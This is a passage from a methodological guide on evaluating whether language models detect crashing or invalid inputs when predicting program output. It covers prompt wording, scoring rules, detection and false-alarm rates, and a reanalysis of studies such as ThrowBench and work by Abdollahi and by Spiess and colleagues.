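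Any comparison between models should set the reasoning level explicitly. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* notes that defaults vary by model, and GPT-5.5's default is medium again. Setting names aren't equivalent across companies either. Chen and colleagues used the label "off" for the "minimal" setting on GPT-5.6 Sol, but for a true no-reasoning setting on the other models they tested with reasoning "off". A tester should record the exact setting sent to each model.

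### Choosing between a silent, a permissive and an explicit prompt

A silent prompt doesn't mention errors, a permissive one allows the model to report an error if there is one, and an explicit one asks directly about errors. For the averaging function and the empty list, they might read:

| Prompt | Wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Complete `assert average([]) == ??` with a literal value. | Whether the model reports an error without an invitation, even if this breaks the answer format |
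| Permissive | What does `average([])` return? If it raises an exception, give the exception type instead. | Whether the model can tell a normal result from a crash when it may report either |
| Explicit | Does `average([])` raise an exception? If so, which type? | Whether the model can find the error when the question directs it to look for one |

A permissive prompt is the best choice for the main test because both kinds of answer fit the format. OpenAI gives similar advice for extracting information from documents, where the prompt should tell the model to enter "null" for a missing field instead of guessing.

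The silent prompt is still worth running alongside it. People debugging code may not think to tell a model that the code could crash, so the silent prompt's result may be closer to what they would see in practice. But it shouldn't be used to measure whether the model can detect errors, because GPT-5.2 scored 15% with the silent prompt and 81% when reporting the error was an acceptable answer.

*ThrowBench* (2025) takes the explicit approach by having models predict which type of exception a program throws. The programs, which people submitted to programming contests in four languages, are generally longer and more complex than CRUXEval's. Asking which exception occurs can reveal that there is one, so an explicit test needs to include programs that run normally and allow "no exception" as an answer. Even then, a good score doesn't show that the model would notice the problem if asked only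 to predict the output.

The permissive prompt's answer format should also distinguish exceptions from returned text. Spiess and colleagues had models write exceptions as text in quotation marks, but a function can return the text "IndexError: list index out of range" without raising an error. Separate labels for "returns", "raises" and "never finishes" avoid that confusion.

Testers should ask what the program does with the input rather than whether the input is valid, since the two answers differ whenever a program silently accepts an invalid input. If they also want to know whether the model considers the input allowed, they should ask in a separate session so that the question doesn't give the model a hint.

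## Scoring answers and reporting error rates

When a prompt allows models to answer with an error, they report errors in many forms. For `average([])`, a model might answer "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", "TypeError", "this will crash" or "an empty list has no average". The tester has to decide which of these count as flagging the input, and that choice can change a model's score by ten points.

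### What counts as a flag

| Rule | Answers it accepts for `average([])` |
|---|---|
| Any objection to the input | all four |
| Any exception | all except "an empty list has no average" |
| Right exception type | "ZeroDivisionError", with or without the message |
| Right message | "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero" |

The loosest rule doesn't suit a question about what the program does, because a function could return None for an empty list. The answer "An empty list has no average" should count as a flag only if the question was whether the input is allowed.

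The strictest rule, which requires the exact error message, can instead undercount correct predictions. Python's messages change between versions, and a model can identify an error correctly without reproducing its wording. Among the 358 inputs that raised a TypeError in the study by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano with the original prompt predicted some error for 58.8%, the right type for 56.0% and the exact message for 48.7%.

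Even the exception type needs a rule for inexact answers. In Python, a KeyError is a kind of LookupError, so a model that answers "LookupError" for a missing dictionary key is correct but less specific than one that answers "KeyError". It's best to decide how to score such answers before looking at any.

Spiess and colleagues scored every crashing input in two ways. "Any match" accepts an answer that mentions any exception, while "strict match" requires the one that Python raised. With both additions to the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 91% by any match and 81% by strict match, a difference of about 82 inputs. Both figures are useful because any match is closer to measuring whether the model detected a problem, and strict match is closer to measuring whether it identified the problem correctly.

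### Searching for words in the answer

They applied these rules by searching the text of each response. At first they searched only for the exception's type or message, but this missed answers such as "This code will crash because arguments must have the same length", which correctly describes a ValueError without naming it. So they added between one and five phrases for four kinds of error, such as "infinite" for endless loops.

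That phrase mattered a lot because endless loops have no standard exception name. Under the original prompt, every correct answer for a loop got credit because it contained the word "infinite".

A word search can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. For example, HumanEval's `find_zero([1])` loops forever. A search for "infinite" alone would miss "the loop never ends" and would accept "this is not an infinite loop, so it returns 0.0". Any-match scoring is especially likely to accept wrong answers, because a model that reasons aloud may mention several exceptions and then rule them all out.

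*ThrowBench* counts the last exception name in the response as the answer. This works when a model considers an IndexError and then settles on a KeyError, but it misreads "KeyError, not IndexError" as IndexError. The labels suggested earlier ("returns", "raises" and "never finishes") avoid most of these errors if the tester scores only the labelled answer. Reading a sample of answers by hand, including some scored as correct, would show how often the automatic scoring fails.

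### Seven kinds of answer

Marking answers only as right or wrong throws away most of what the test can reveal. Seven classes cover what a model can do with a valid input that runs normally (a "normal input" below) or with a crashing one:

| Input | Answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | returns 3 | correct value |
| [2, 4] | returns 4 | wrong value |
| [2, 4] | raises TypeError | false alarm |
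| [] | returns 0 | fabricated output |
| [] | raises ZeroDivisionError | correct flag |
| [] | raises TypeError | flag with the wrong reason |
| either | no answer that the tester can extract | unreadable answer |

Inputs that cause an endless loop belong with the crashing inputs, and the correct flag for them is "never finishes". Invalid inputs that the program silently accepts need a separate group. A model that predicts a TypeError for `average({2: "a", 4: "b"})` is wrong, but counting this as a false alarm would overstate how often the model flags valid inputs.

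The study of invalid programs, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, uses a similar scheme, in which "wrong rule" means that the model correctly called a program invalid but cited the wrong rule of the language. Its main accuracy figure counts these answers as errors. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B recognised that a program took the remainder of a division by zero, but got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. A reader who wants to know whether models notice invalid programs would want such answers counted separately from claims that the program runs.

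How much a correct explanation matters depends on what the user will do with the answer. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) tested models on notebooks, documents in which a programmer runs code one block at a time. The models had to predict whether the next block would crash and explain why. The test set contained 111 crashing notebooks and a repaired version of each. Given only the code, GPT-5 flagged 79 of the crashing notebooks (71.2%) and correctly explained the crash in 63 (56.8%). Of the other 16 explanations, 5 were partly right and 11 were entirely wrong.

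Explanations take a lot of work to score because somebody has to read them. One researcher judged all 501, and a second independently judged 222. They agreed closely, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Exception types are much easier to check, although a model can name the right type for the wrong reason.

### What to do with unreadable answers

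Unreadable answers can reverse a conclusion. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked models whether C programs had properties such as memory safety, and counted unreadable answers as wrong. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of a tool finding bugs and let it reason before answering, its accuracy on programs that did have the property fell from 90.7% to 78.0%. This looks like a sharp rise in false alarms.

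The drop came from the model writing longer responses, some of which reached the length limit before giving an answer. Among readable answers, accuracy barely changed, from 91.2% to 90.8%.

Leaving out unreadable answers could make the test easier, because a model is probably more likely to run out of space on a long or difficult program. The tester can count these answers as wrong in the main score and report how many there were for normal and crashing inputs separately, so that readers can work out the score without them.

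### Four rates

The main measures come from a few counts of the sorted answers. The last column shows these measures for GPT-5's predictions in the notebook study, ignoring its explanations. GPT-5 flagged 79 of 111 crashing notebooks and 21 of 111 repaired ones.

| Measure | Formula | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flagged crashing inputs / all crashing inputs | 79/111 = 71.2% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged normal inputs / all normal inputs | 21/111 = 18.9% |
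| Precision | flagged crashing inputs / all flagged inputs | 79/100 = 79.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | 76.1% |

Papers often call the detection rate "recall" or "sensitivity". None of the four measures depends on whether the predicted value is correct, so a model that gives 4 as the average of [2, 4] scores as well as one that gives 3. The tester must therefore also report the share of correct values on normal inputs. The formula for balanced accuracy works only if every answer is readable. Otherwise, "1 − false-alarm rate" would count unreadable answers on normal inputs in the model's favour, and the tester should instead use the share of normal inputs for which the model predicted a value.

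When explanations are scored too, precision depends on how we count flags that identify a real crash but explain it wrongly. Wang and colleagues treat these as missed crashes, which removes the 16 badly explained flags from the precision formula and gives 63 out of 84, or 75%. But a programmer using the tool would see all 100 flags, of which only 63 point to a real crash and explain it correctly.

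Balanced accuracy is useful because a model can't raise it by exploiting the mix of cases. A model that always answers "error" scores 50%, and so does one that never answers "error". *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that this measure, which it calls macro recall, stays the same when one class of cases grows, as long as the model's error rates within each class don't change. Ordinary accuracy can change with the mix. In the collection from which Bayer and colleagues drew their C programs, the property holds in about 80% of cases, so a model could get about 80% ordinary accuracy by always saying that it holds.

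The evaluation used equal numbers of programs where the property held and programs where it didn't, because always answering that it held would be right 80% of the time on the original 80/20 mix. Before its extra training, Qwen3-8B was right on 90.7% of the programs where the property held but only 49.4% of those where it didn't. On the original mix, those rates would give an accuracy of about 82%, barely above that 80%.

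Balanced accuracy still involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers on 1,000 cases, 83 of them violations. Classifier A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while classifier B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher ordinary accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%), and Collot and colleagues consider A better.

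There is a good argument for using balanced accuracy to measure how often different models misbehave. But with so few violations, it gives one missed violation the same weight as about eleven false alarms. A developer who has to investigate every flag might reasonably choose B. Detection and false-alarm rates should therefore be reported alongside balanced accuracy.

### What ThrowBench's scores measure

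The mix of cases has a large effect on scores on ThrowBench, an exception-prediction test from March 2025. Prenner and Robbes built it from contest submissions that crashed, then added some correct programs. Of its 2,466 programs in Python, Java, C# and Ruby, only 221 (about 9%) run without an exception.

Bieber, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs*, ran 2.44 million Python contest submissions from CodeNet, the large collection that ThrowBench also draws on, and 93.4% finished without an error. They made a test set in which about half the programs ran normally. ThrowBench nearly reverses the natural proportions, so most of its programs end in an error. The study of invalid programs is similar, with only one valid program in six.

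Six open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were tested with a prompt that listed the possible exceptions for each language. Their scores ranged from 19.0% for CodeLlama to 38.2% for Qwen2.5 Coder. All six date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Gemini 3 Pro later gave the right exception for 98% of crashing inputs when the prompt allowed that answer, though on much shorter programs.

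ThrowBench pools all the exception types and reports F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Opitz shows that pooled precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy when every case has one right answer and receives one prediction. Qwen2.5 Coder's precision was 40.8% and its recall 35.9%, so some of its responses evidently contained no prediction that the scoring program could use. If that explains the whole gap, about 12% of its responses had no usable prediction.

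The headline score is close to the share of programs for which the model named the right outcome, and for 91% of programs that outcome is an exception. A model that wrongly predicted an exception for every correct program would lose at most nine points, while one that predicted every crash but always named the wrong exception would score at most 9%. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can name the right exception, so a low score doesn't mean that the model failed to predict the crashes.

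ThrowBench also gives a separate F1 score for "no exception", but that score too depends on the mix of normal and crashing programs. The Python set has 75 normal programs and 759 crashing ones. If a model correctly predicted "no exception" for 80% of the normal programs and wrongly predicted it for 20% of the crashing ones, its "no exception" predictions would be right 60 times and wrong about 152 times, for an F1 of 42%. With 75 programs of each kind, the same model would get 80%. The published scores for this class, which range from 9% to 30.5%, therefore can't be used as a false-alarm rate.

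### When crashes are rare

Precision changes even more dramatically when a model leaves the test set and meets ordinary code. Take a detector that catches 91% of crashing inputs and raises false alarms on 4% of normal ones, roughly GPT-5.2's results with both additions to the prompt. (The 4% is approximate, since Spiess and colleagues measured it only on inputs that the model had previously got right.)

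Suppose half of 10,000 inputs crash the program. The detector flags 4,550 of the 5,000 crashing inputs and 200 of the 5,000 normal ones, so about 96% of its flags are right. If only 1% of the inputs crash the program, the detector flags 91 of the 100 crashing inputs and 396 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about 19% of its 487 flags are right.

| Share of inputs that crash | Flags that are right | Balanced accuracy |
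|---|---|---|
| 91% (as in ThrowBench) | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 71.7% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 18.7% | 93.5% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If a share p of inputs crash, precision is (detection rate × p) / (detection rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)). For this detector, more than half the flags are wrong when fewer than about 4% of inputs crash.

Ordinary accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector is useful when the crash rate is 1%. A model that never flags anything would be 99% accurate, compared with 96% for the detector.

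For 90% of its flags to be correct at that crash rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Even if it raised no false alarms on 1,000 normal inputs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Bringing that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal inputs with no false alarms. A tester who cares about routine use should therefore devote much of the test set to normal inputs.

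The calculation also assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same outside the test. They may not, because real crashes might be subtler than the ones a tester invents.

### Requiring every answer for a program to be right

All these rates treat each input separately. Spiess and colleagues also report program-level strict robustness (PSR), the share of programs for which the model predicts every output correctly. They score each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, multiply the scores within each program, and average the products over all programs.

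| Model | Correct on altered inputs (%) | PSR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 97.2 |

These results are for the original prompt, with ten altered inputs per program. Spiess and colleagues argue that a model which truly understands a program should get all ten right. That seems a little harsh, since a model can understand the code and still slip in a long calculation. But PSR does show how mistakes are distributed across programs, which accuracy doesn't. If GPT-5.2's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of programs. It did so for 56%, so its mistakes must cluster in particular programs.

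PSR tends to fall as the number of inputs per program rises, so two scores are comparable only if that number is the same. The published version also leaves out the crashing inputs.

PSR extends easily to invalid inputs. On the twelve-input tests that Abdollahi and colleagues built, a program would count only if the model got all twelve answers right. A model that never reports errors could still get 83% of those answers right, but its PSR would be zero, as would the PSR of a model that always reports an error.

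For the extended measure to be fair, every program needs the same number of inputs of each kind. The tester has to exclude programs with no crashing input, since a model could pass them without ever reporting an error. The tester also has to say whether an answer counts as right when the model flags an invalid input but gives the wrong reason. It helps to report separate shares of programs with all regular inputs right, all edge cases right and all invalid inputs right, so that readers can see which kind of input lowered the score.

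### A minimum report

The table below shows the minimum information a reader needs, using invented results for a test of 100 programs, each with ten normal inputs and two that make it crash.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 normal inputs (500 regular, 500 edge-case), 200 crashing; no silently accepted inputs |
| Setup | permissive prompt, printed in full; reasoning set to "medium"; one run per input |
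| Match rule | exception type in the labelled answer; message ignored |
| Answers on normal inputs | 930 correct values, 28 wrong values, 40 false alarms, 2 unreadable |
| Answers on crashing inputs | 163 correct flags, 19 flags with the wrong reason, 16 fabricated outputs, 2 unreadable |
| Detection rate | 91.0% for any exception, 81.5% for the right type |
| False-alarm rate | 4.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, any exception | 93.4%, with unreadable answers counted as wrong |
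| Precision, any exception | 82.0% on this test; about 19% if 1% of inputs crash |
| Programs with all 12 answers right | 61 of 100, requiring the right exception type |

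## Comparing results on regular, edge-case and invalid inputs

Abdollahi and colleagues published the fullest comparison of the three kinds of input in late 2025, using twelve-input tests. The four models they tested recognised about 91% of the invalid inputs, whereas in another study GPT-5.2 reported an error for only 15% of crashing inputs under CRUXEval's original prompt. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference in prompts, though the studies also differ in other ways.

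### How the study worked

Of the 427 Python programs, 164 were the full set of HumanEval+ tasks, which average 8 lines of code. The other 263 were the medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and average 12 lines.

Abdollahi and colleagues chose five regular inputs per program by dividing the possible inputs into groups and picking representative values from the collections' tests. They used extremes such as zero, an empty string or the largest permitted number for the five edge cases. They wrote the two invalid inputs by hand and checked that each crashed the program.

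They gave every input to four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model gave 5,124 answers, for a total of 20,496. On an invalid input, a model succeeded if it recognised the input as invalid instead of giving an output. The paper doesn't mention requiring the right type of exception, so its results are most comparable to the "any match" scores in the study by Spiess and colleagues.

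The OpenAI model listed as "GPT-4o" in the results section is almost certainly o4-mini. The abstract and methods both list o4-mini, and the study deliberately chose reasoning models, whereas GPT-4o is an older model without built-in reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, the name also appears as "GPT-o4 mini" and "GPT-4o mini".

A more serious uncertainty is whether the models were told that they could answer with an error. The researchers don't state this in the paper, and they leave the full prompts to a separate replication package. They do report that they asked for explicit reasoning and told the models to pay attention to the order of execution and to how values depend on one another. They also tried several wordings and kept one that gave consistent outputs across models.

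### Recomputing the failure rates

The paper gives success rates in a chart and failure counts in a table, from which the failure rates can be calculated. HumanEval+ has 164 programs with five regular inputs each, so four models gave 164 × 5 × 4 = 3,280 answers on regular inputs. The models failed on 44, 25, 39 and 48 of these, a total of 156 (4.8%). Each program also had two invalid inputs, which gave 1,312 answers and 62 failures.

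| Collection | Regular | Edge case | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 156 / 3,280 = 4.8% | 348 / 3,280 = 10.6% | 62 / 1,312 = 4.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 347 / 5,260 = 6.6% | 573 / 5,260 = 10.9% | 230 / 2,104 = 10.9% |

The models failed on edge cases about as often in both collections, but they missed invalid inputs more than twice as often on LiveCodeBench as in the other collection. Every model's miss rate for invalid inputs was 5 to 7 percentage points higher there.

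One possible reason is that LiveCodeBench's programs are longer, so a fault can lie further from the call. Another is that the invalid inputs, which were written by hand for each program, were subtler for the contest problems. The paper doesn't break down the misses by kind of invalid input, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Abdollahi and colleagues write that all the models fail roughly twice as often on edge cases as on regular inputs. The pooled ratio is 1.8, but it varies a lot between models. It is 3.8 for o4-mini (191 failures on edge cases against 50 on regular inputs) and 1.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

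### Are invalid inputs easier than edge cases?

The paper also concludes that all the models do better on invalid inputs than on edge cases. The separate failure rates only partly support this. A negative number in the last column of the table below means the model failed less often on invalid inputs.

| Collection | Model | Regular (%) | Edge case (%) | Invalid (%) | Invalid minus edge case, in points (95% interval) |
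|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8 | 12.6 | 2.1 | −10.4 (−14.3 to −6.5) |
| HumanEval+ | o4-mini | 3.0 | 10.2 | 1.8 | −8.4 (−11.9 to −4.9) |
| HumanEval+ | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.9 | 10.2 | 7.3 | −2.9 (−7.4 to 1.5) |
| HumanEval+ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 9.4 | 7.6 | −1.8 (−5.9 to 2.4) |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 7.2 | −6.1 (−9.5 to −2.6) |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.7 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0.9 (−3.1 to 4.9) |
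| LiveCodeBench | o4-mini | 1.9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 (−2.2 to 4.1) |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 4.3 (0.8 to 7.9) |

On HumanEval+ all four models failed less often on invalid inputs, as the paper claims. On LiveCodeBench only DeepSeek-R1 did.

The 95% intervals show how much of each difference could be due to the particular programs in the test. Where an interval includes zero, we can't tell from the data which kind of input is harder for that model. By this standard, the claim holds for o4-mini on HumanEval+ and for DeepSeek-R1 on both collections. Gemini's result on LiveCodeBench narrowly points the other way, but with eight comparisons, one result that marginal could easily be due to chance.

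An ordinary interval would treat every input as independent evidence, but a model's results on inputs to the same program might be correlated. If a model misunderstands the code, it could get both invalid inputs wrong for the same reason, and the test would then provide less evidence than the number of inputs suggests.

The paper's table also gives the number of different programs behind each count of failures, so we can check whether misses on the same program are related. Claude 4 Sonnet missed 76 invalid inputs on LiveCodeBench across 71 programs, so it missed both inputs for five programs. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect about 5.5 such programs (263 × 0.144²). Across all models and both collections, there were 18 double misses, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Sharing a program therefore makes almost no difference to the intervals for invalid inputs.

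Failures on valid inputs cluster in certain programs. Claude's 127 failures on LiveCodeBench's regular inputs fell in 74 programs, whereas unrelated failures would have fallen in about 105. The table doesn't show how many failures each program had, so the intervals above assume the worst case for edge-case inputs, in which the repeated failures fall in as few programs as possible. The intervals also assume that a program's edge-case failures are unrelated to its invalid-input failures, which can't be confirmed from the published counts.

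Even a clear difference in results would not show that recognising an invalid input is easier than understanding an edge case, because a model only has to say that an invalid input fails, whereas it has to give the exact value for an edge case. One wrong digit in a long number counts as a failure. A crash also tends to shorten the calculation the model has to do, and a missing argument leaves nothing to calculate.

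DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet failed almost equally often on valid inputs (435 and 437 times out of 4,270), but Claude missed 100 of the 854 invalid inputs and DeepSeek-R1 missed only 45. A model's accuracy on valid inputs is evidently a poor guide to how often it will recognise invalid ones.

### What goes wrong on valid inputs

To find out why models failed, three of the researchers labelled the reasoning trace behind each wrong answer, and three others reviewed the labels. They sorted the failures into nine categories. The counts below are sums of the paper's figures for all four models and both collections.

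| Category | Example | Regular | Edge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 191 | 479 |
| Indexing | confuses two neighbouring positions in a list | 72 | 55 |
| Misreported final output | finds the right string, then copies it wrongly | 50 | 66 |
| Skipped statements | leaves out updates inside a loop | 59 | 54 |
| Unchecked facts or logic | accepts 2639 as a prime factor without testing it | 36 | 63 |
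| Misread input | gets the length of a string wrong | 26 | 71 |
| Control flow | treats a false condition as true | 35 | 54 |
| Misjudged built-in function | gives the wrong result for a hash function | 21 | 34 |
| Hallucination | invents large numbers, or an error that doesn't occur | 5 | 29 |

Computation errors make up 670 of the 1,400 classified failures, or 48%. The paper names control flow and indexing as the next most common, but by its own counts control flow comes seventh. (The categories also leave 24 of the 1,424 failures on valid inputs unaccounted for.)

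Computation also explains most of the difficulty of edge cases. Edge-case inputs produced 410 more classified failures than regular inputs, and 288 of these were computation errors. Many edge cases contain very large numbers or very long lists. One required Claude to convert 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 to binary. In another, Gemini had to count the items in a list of 50 copies of "a" and 50 of "b", and counted 48 of each.

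These mistakes have little to do with whether a model understands which inputs a program accepts. Some come from questions that are hardly a fair test of reading code. In the hash example, Claude had to compute an MD5 hash, which takes dozens of rounds of arithmetic that no programmer would try by hand.

Some of the labels are doubtful. Abdollahi and colleagues' example of misread input is a string of zeros and ones. They say it has 28 characters and fault Gemini for giving its length as 26, but the string printed in the paper has 26. Either two characters are missing from the paper or Gemini had the length right.

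In another example, Claude expected a loop to run from −11 to −1, but the loop never runs. The program finds the largest prime factor of a number, and the starting value suggests that the input was −11. Negative numbers don't normally have a largest prime factor, so it's odd to count this input as valid, and it looks more like a case of silent acceptance.

### False alarms and the missing analysis

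The hallucination category includes false alarms under the name "hallucinated runtime error", such as Gemini's mistaken time-limit prediction.

The category contains only 34 failures, or 0.2% of the 17,080 answers on valid inputs, and some of those were invented numbers rather than invented errors. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but 0.2% is not a false-alarm rate, because the researchers sorted failures by cause. If a model predicted an IndexError because it misread the length of a list, they may have classified the failure as misread input. The paper doesn't count false alarms separately, so readers can't calculate precision or balanced accuracy from it.

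The nine categories also don't explain why models miss invalid inputs. Abdollahi and colleagues counted 292 such misses, but their table of causes covers only regular and edge-case inputs. Their analysis of where in the code each trace first went wrong is also limited to those inputs. In that analysis, slightly more than half the failures began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic operation.

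They left invalid inputs out of that second analysis because, they write, the location of the failure doesn't apply to such inputs. That is true of a call with a missing argument, since no line of the function runs, but not of every invalid input. Given the unknown symbol "x", `parse_music` crashes at a particular lookup, so a trace that continues past that lookup has gone wrong there. Labelling the 292 misses this way would show whether the models overlooked the fault or noticed it and gave a value anyway.

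### Longer runs and disabled reasoning

Chen and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They used only valid inputs, but their results show how much errors depend on the length of the run and on reasoning. The table gives the percentage of final outputs that each model predicted correctly, excluding the few requests that got no response.

| Model | Reasoning | Shorter run (%) | Longer run (%) |
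|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 |

Three models were tested both on shorter runs with reasoning off or minimal and on longer runs with high reasoning. All three did better on the longer runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, got 46% of the shorter runs right with minimal reasoning and 77% of the longer runs right with high reasoning.

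Both runs in a pair use the same code, so differences between programs can't explain the drop. In 2,397 matched comparisons on Python programs, a model got the shorter run right and the longer one wrong 528 times, and did the reverse 147 times. With high reasoning, the imbalance was much greater, at 339 to 26. Allowing for several results coming from the same program, Chen and colleagues estimate that accuracy fell by an average of 15.9 points, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1. For the four high-reasoning settings, it fell by 22.8 points.

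They do not attribute the errors to length alone, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer. Within each kind of task, doubling the number of executed steps raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, and the interval was also consistent with no effect. The edge cases in the earlier study have the same problem, since many are both longer and numerically harder than the regular inputs.

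The researchers also stopped some of the longer runs mid-loop and asked for the current values of several variables. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 65.5% of these questions correctly with high reasoning and 7.8% with minimal reasoning. These results are more relevant to invalid inputs because a model often needs such values to predict a deep fault, such as a failed lookup on the 500th pass through a loop. Even a strong model could therefore miss a deep fault because it has lost track of the program's state, rather than because it is reluctant to report an error.

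More complicated code does not reliably lead to more errors, at least in short, self-contained programs. Abdollahi and colleagues found that the programs on which models failed had, on average, fewer possible paths through the code than those on which they succeeded. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between errors and the number of paths.

Results may differ on real software. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 500 problems from standard benchmarks and widely used Python projects. Average performance at predicting outputs was 36% lower on the more complex problems than on the simpler ones. The more complex problems were code from real projects, which often depends on outside libraries and other parts of the same project. The other two studies would have measured little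 of that difficulty.

### Why the two main studies disagree

The low detection rates come from Spiess and colleagues, who used inputs that crash CRUXEval's functions. The table compares their study with the three-category study, using their any-match scores.

| | Abdollahi and colleagues | Spiess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs flagged | 88% to 95%, depending on the model | 15% to 73% with the original prompt; 91% to 99.6% with both additions |
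| Models | DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano |
| Reasoning | reasoning models, with a prompt asking for explicit steps | default settings, with a prompt forbidding extra text |
| Invalid or crashing inputs | written by hand to break the program's rules | made automatically by changing valid inputs |

Once the prompt mentioned exceptions, the two sets of results were close. The disagreement is really between the three-category study and CRUXEval's original prompt.

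The high rates came from the older models, so better models can't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 89% of the invalid inputs in its test, while Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and larger model, flagged only 51% of the crashing inputs under the original prompt.

Reasoning probably accounts for some of the difference, especially for GPT-5.2, which seems to have answered without any. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano were probably both reasoning by default, and under the original prompt they still missed 49% and 27% of the crashing inputs, respectively. No model in the three-category study missed more than 12%. That study's prompt also asked for the reasoning steps, so a model could mention an error there even if the final answer had to be a value.

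The kind of invalid input clearly matters as well. Under the original prompt, Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified 45 of the 54 KeyErrors but just 1 of 73 AttributeErrors and 19 of 358 TypeErrors. The prompt's wording was the same for all of them, so the demand for a literal value can't be the whole reason that GPT-5.2 stayed silent about the others. (Some of these inputs belong to the same program, so the figures rest on fewer independent cases than they appear to.)

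A different mix of inputs could therefore produce a very different score. Abdollahi and colleagues included shallow faults such as missing arguments and null values. The automatic method in the other study changes values but keeps their types, so it would rarely produce such obvious faults. Most of its TypeErrors must arise inside the function, for instance when the code adds a number to a piece of text from a list.

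Still, the evidence is strongest for the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues added only the exception wording and kept the models and inputs the same, the share of crashing inputs flagged rose from 15% to 89% for GPT-5.2, from 51% to 99% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 73% to 94% for GPT-5 Nano. These increases are enough to close the whole gap between the studies. Neither study varied reasoning or the kind of invalid input while holding everything else constant, so the size of those effects is unknown.

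The most likely explanation is that the prompt in the three-category study allowed models to report errors, or at least didn't discourage them from doing so. The full wording in its replication package could support or undermine this. A stronger check would be to test the same model on both sets of inputs under both prompts, with reasoning fixed. If the prompt is the main cause, the model should also score badly on the hand-written inputs under CRUXEval's original wording. If it still scores around 90% on them, those inputs were probably just easier to recognise as invalid.

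### Which models the results cover

No published test appears to cover all three kinds of input on models released in 2026. The three-category results cover four models from the first half of 2025, and the results on inputs that crash CRUXEval's functions cover three from the second half. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested have been given only valid inputs.

Newer models probably make fewer of the computation errors that were most common in 2025. It is harder to guess whether they also miss fewer invalid inputs, because accuracy on valid inputs is a poor guide to how often a model misses invalid ones.

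## Why models miss invalid inputs and what reduces the misses

Abdollahi and colleagues didn't classify the 292 invalid inputs that their models missed, so evidence about the causes has to come from other studies. The most direct evidence is Spiess and colleagues' breakdown by exception type, which shows that under CRUXEval's original prompt, their models detected some kinds of error far more often than others.

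### Results by exception type

The table gives the percentage of crashing inputs for which each model named the right exception.

| Exception | Cases | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyError | 54 | 83 | 98 | 94 |
| IndexError | 138 | 25 | 62 | 95 |
| ValueError | 152 | 15 | 76 | 82 |
| TypeError | 358 | 5 | 28 | 56 |
| AttributeError | 73 | 1 | 26 | 94 |
| Endless loop | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

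It leaves out four types with ten cases or fewer. One is ZeroDivisionError, the error `average([])` raises, which has only five cases. The endless loops are also weak evidence because all 36 come from 11 programs.

KeyErrors make up 6% of the crashing inputs but more than a third of GPT-5.2's correct answers.

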